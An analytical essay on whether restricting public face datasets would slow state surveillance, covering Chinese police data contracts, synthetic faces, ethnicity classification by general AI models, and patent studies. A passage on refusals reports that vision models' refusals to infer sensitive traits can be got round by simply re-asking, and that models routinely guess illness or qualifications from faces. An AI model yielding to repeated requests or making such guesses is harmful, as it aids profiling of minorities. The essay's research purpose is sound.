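A recognition model learns from several pictures of each person. WebFace42M averages 21 per person, but an identity-card office may have only one or two, however many people it covers. Street cameras can supply more because they film the same people repeatedly, and police can give a company access to the footage as part of a contract.

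Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether such access helps companies develop more software. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and found that 1,095 had won at least one contract. One city police force in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

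The economists could not see what data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of cameras. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, since a dense network captures the same face more often. They then counted the software products that each firm registered before and after its first police contract. In simplified form, they measured

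effect of data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract.

Any police contract can bring a firm money and connections, so comparing two groups of police suppliers helps to separate those benefits from the effect of data.

Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts increased their commercial output by 1.9 products more than firms with data-scarce contracts did, a difference equal to 20.2 percent of their earlier output. For government products, the difference was 2.9, or 51.9 percent. Firms with data-scarce contracts increased their commercial output by about 5.8 products, so the additional data made commercial growth about a third larger.

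The two groups released software at similar rates before their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. But cameras per person only roughly indicate what data a firm received, and a count of products doesn't measure how accurate they are. The program that sorted products into commercial and government software was right only about 72 percent of the time. The study also covers face recognition in general, not ethnicity detection.

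When governments feel threatened, they may give companies more of this data. Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* that local unrest in China led officials to buy more face recognition.

Some companies also run the cameras. Healy describes projects in Xinjiang that Hikvision finances, builds and then operates for years, including a $53 million system in Pishan county under a contract that expires in 2040. Hikvision says it neither controls nor knows how its technology is used there. But it operates the county's cameras and has advertised for people to label images in Xinjiang, so it has little need for footage of American students.

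### Faces of people who don't exist

Developers can also train recognition software on computer-generated faces. The software needs many varied pictures of each invented person, so the generator has to change the lighting, pose and expression without turning one person into another.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues reviewed 25 synthetic face datasets and compared the accuracy of models trained on them, using five standard benchmarks. Models trained on the best two, VariFace and VIGFace, scored 95.67 and 94.91 percent, while a model trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces, scored 94.70 percent. The creators of VariFace and VIGFace have not released them, but models trained on the best public synthetic datasets came close, at 93.52 and 93.22 percent.

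However, CASIA-WebFace is easy to match because it is far smaller than WebFace42M. Matching it doesn't show that synthetic faces can replace the best real datasets.

Synthetic faces don't remove the need for real ones either. Most generators learn from photographs of real faces, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues list ethically sourced training pictures as a requirement for the field. They also consider synthetic benchmarks less reliable than real ones. A developer can use a generator to produce more faces from a particular ethnic group, but the results will be poor if the training photographs include few members of that group.

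Producing face images with one method based on three-dimensional models cost about $7,200 per 100,000 images, or $72,000 for a million. A police ministry could easily afford that, but a doctoral student would find it harder.

### Asking a general model

An agency might be able to classify faces without building a face dataset. CLIP, for example, is a general image-and-language model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. It turns both pictures and phrases into embeddings. A user can write a phrase for each ethnic group, and the software picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to that of the face.

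In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), CLIP assigned 95.3 percent of faces to the correct one of four racial groups, nearly matching the 95.7 percent scored by the specialised FairFace classifier. But an image generator had made the faces to specification, and the test left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. Real faces seem harder to classify. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, FairFace scored 89.95 percent on four groups in a set of real photographs.

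Scores for chatbots vary even more. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), GPT-4o chose the correct group out of six for 76.4 percent of about 11,000 photographs. In *HumaniBench* (2025), which used different pictures, GPT-4o scored 58.3 percent on race and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60.0 percent. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to what chatbots can do now.

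An agency with some labelled faces can get better results by training a small classifier on a general model's embeddings. The best classifier in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) used embeddings from a small DeepSeek model. It sorted faces into four ethnic groups with 95.84 percent accuracy when tested on people who were not in the training pictures. Girrbach and colleagues adapted a different general model to label web images and reached 87.4 percent.

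None of these tests measured whether a model could tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese. Their categories are mostly as broad as "Asian" or "Black", and *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that a score on FairFace pictures measures only agreement with annotators. Even if a classifier correctly labeled 95 percent of each group, most of the people it flagged as Uyghur would be Han Chinese in places where Uyghurs are rare.

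General models are also much worse than specialised software at recognising individuals. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini was right 90.0 percent of the time on average when judging whether two pictures showed the same person, but only 80.1 percent of the time for Asian women. Software that makes so many mistakes can't usefully search a watchlist of thousands. An agency could therefore use a general model to sort faces by race, but would still need a specialised model to track particular people.

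### Do the makers of general models block this?

Some AI companies forbid forms of surveillance in their terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit using biometric data to infer sensitive traits, identifying people remotely in real time in public spaces, and building face recognition databases without consent. Anthropic bans discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity and religion, and forbids customers to have AI agents use face recognition software or compile profiles based on people's protected traits.

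These companies can close a police force's account if they notice it breaking the rules, but they can't cut off an agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. CLIP and many newer models are free to download.

A model may also refuse to answer. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models refused to answer questions about people in images from five ethnic groups. Depending on the group, Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49 to 65 percent of the time and Qwen2-VL 35 to 51 percent. The other four, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2 percent of the time. In *FaceXBench* (2025), the larger GPT-4o often refused to answer the questions on bias and fairness.

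Some refusals are easy to get round. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested requests to alter pictures of people to reflect sensitive traits such as sexual orientation. GPT refused more often than Gemini, but sometimes accepted a request that it had refused before. If a model refused 60 percent of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who asked three times would get an answer with probability

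1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent.

Models often make other unjustified guesses about people. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asked eight models about things a face can't reveal, such as illness or professional qualifications. The models routinely guessed, and the worst guessed on 99 percent of these questions. The researchers did not test requests to find members of a persecuted minority, which companies may block more strictly. Still, if one model refused an agency's request, the agency could switch to another that didn't.

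### What agencies still get from public research

One argument for restricting research datasets is that an agency with a gallery of identified faces but no training data can download a recognition model that a student trained on a public face dataset. Models trained on withdrawn datasets still circulate, so a restriction now would mainly keep agencies from getting later, better models.

Benchmarks are useful even to companies with plenty of footage. DukeMTMC had labels, which raw video from a railway station lacks, showing which figures on different cameras were the same person. A company could therefore use it to check whether its tracking software worked and compare the result with its rivals'. Police suppliers could pay people to label the footage they already have, but that would take time and would not produce a score that outsiders recognised.

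Public research may also make ethnicity detection seem more respectable. An engineer who has seen a respected journal publish a method for recognising Uyghurs may be less likely to object when her employer asks for one. However, there is little direct evidence that companies or engineers have changed their plans because a dataset or journal was closed to them.

In 2021, Healy estimated the work needed to assemble faces for a Uyghur detector. A ready-made labelled dataset would save a developer most of that work, which supports restricting ethnic labels. But general models can now do much of the sorting, and the estimate matters less for Chinese police, who have identity photographs with official ethnic labels.

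Even the study of police contracts gives some support to restrictions. About 86 percent of the firms Beraja and colleagues identified had won no government contract, so they presumably got their data elsewhere. Some could have relied on public datasets, though many may have bought finished software or sold very little. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* reports Yang's view that face recognition companies have languished in the United States and Europe because they were denied government data. If he is right, a lack of data can hold back a whole industry, though governments control far more of that data than universities do.

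### Counting surveillance patents

The broadest evidence on how public research contributes to surveillance comes from patents. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) studied more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from a leading computer vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited such papers.

Among the 1990s papers that any patent had cited, 50 percent had been cited in at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s the share was 79 percent. Many more papers were being cited in patents by then, 2,327 compared with 664, so the number linked to surveillance rose more than fivefold:

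0.50 × 664 ≈ 332

0.79 × 2,327 ≈ 1,838

To decide which patents concerned surveillance, the researchers first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. They listed words that suggested a technology collected data about people or the places they use. They checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often meant computer memory. A program then classed a patent as surveillance if it contained any word on the final list.

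The list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "office", "hand" and "purchase". A patent for controlling a video game with gestures could therefore count, and so might one for a parcel-sorting machine if its text includes "on the other hand". The figures from Kalluri and colleagues are not a count of police technology, because they define surveillance broadly, as gathering data that can be connected to other people, and would defend including many ordinary products.

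The counting method may also explain part of the rise. A paper needed only one matching patent, so papers cited in more patents were more likely to qualify. If half of all patents contained a listed word, a paper cited in one patent would have a 50 percent chance of being linked to surveillance, and a paper cited in three would have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³). However, older papers have had longer to collect citations, which would work against this explanation.

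The close reading is better evidence that the field focuses on people. In the sample, 90 percent of papers and 86 percent of patents concerned data about humans, and 71 percent of papers and 65 percent of patents dealt with bodies or body parts. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. According to Nature Asia (2025), that version also reports the fivefold rise and the 90 and 86 percent figures. Trinity College Dublin names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as the institutions producing the most research linked to surveillance.

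A citation in a patent doesn't show that anyone used a dataset. An inventor may cite a paper to explain how an invention differs from it, or may borrow its method and train on private footage. A company may also never build what it patents. The study therefore supports the claim that surveillance companies draw on published ideas, but provides little evidence on whether restricting public face images would slow them down.

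It is also hard to know how much research these companies do in private. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* points out that studies of published papers miss classified work and unpublished industry research.

### What would settle the argument?

The two sides disagree most directly about what surveillance companies train on. If Megvii and Hikvision develop their police products entirely from their own footage, withholding research images will hardly affect them. Training records from a court case or a leak could show what the companies use. Planting faces in a dataset might also reveal its use, but only in software that outsiders can test.

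They also disagree about how much a newcomer depends on public data. Researchers could test this by giving several small teams the same budget to build recognition software. Half the teams could use public face datasets and the models trained on them, while the others used only synthetic faces and general models. If both groups did equally well on poor street images, restricting datasets of real faces would achieve little. If the teams with public face data did much better, that would support restricting it.

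The decisive test for ethnicity detection is whether a general model can pick out a particular minority in realistic pictures. Uyghur and Han volunteers outside China could take part in a private test that measured false alarms as well as correct answers. If the model did well, keeping ethnic labels out of research datasets would no longer protect Uyghurs much. Publishing that result could help the police choose a model, so the testers should tell the model's maker first and might have to keep the details secret.

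The effect on respectability is harder to measure. One could follow companies after conferences refused to publish their research on detecting ethnicity, and check several years later whether their products still detected it. This would require testing the software or seeing the contracts. Company websites aren't enough, because several Chinese companies removed mentions of Uyghur detection after journalists asked about them.

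### Who would lose the most?

The table ranks agencies by how much restricting future research datasets would probably hinder them. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above and on who owned the face galleries in the documented cases. Most belonged to governments.

| Agency | What it already has | Cost of a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| National police with large domestic suppliers, as in China | Identity photographs, street footage and sometimes official ethnic labels | Almost none |
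| Police or border agency that buys finished software | Its own gallery | Small, unless its supplier relies on public data |
| Government with photographs but no face recognition industry, as in Zimbabwe | Voter or identity photographs | Small while foreign companies will sell to it |
| Small agency or new company building its own software | Few photographs, plus free models already in circulation | Moderate, because it loses newer models and benchmarks |
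| Any agency seeking a group that official records don't identify | Photographs that don't show who belongs to the group | Potentially large |

An agency in the last row could be a government that has a photograph of every citizen but no list of who is transgender or gay. To build a training set, it would have to find such people and collect their pictures, unless a research team that had already done so shared its data. The HRT Transgender Dataset covered few people, but ordinary face datasets contain few repeated pictures of the same person before and after hormone treatment, so its creators' choice of whom to share it with could have mattered even to a state with millions of photographs.
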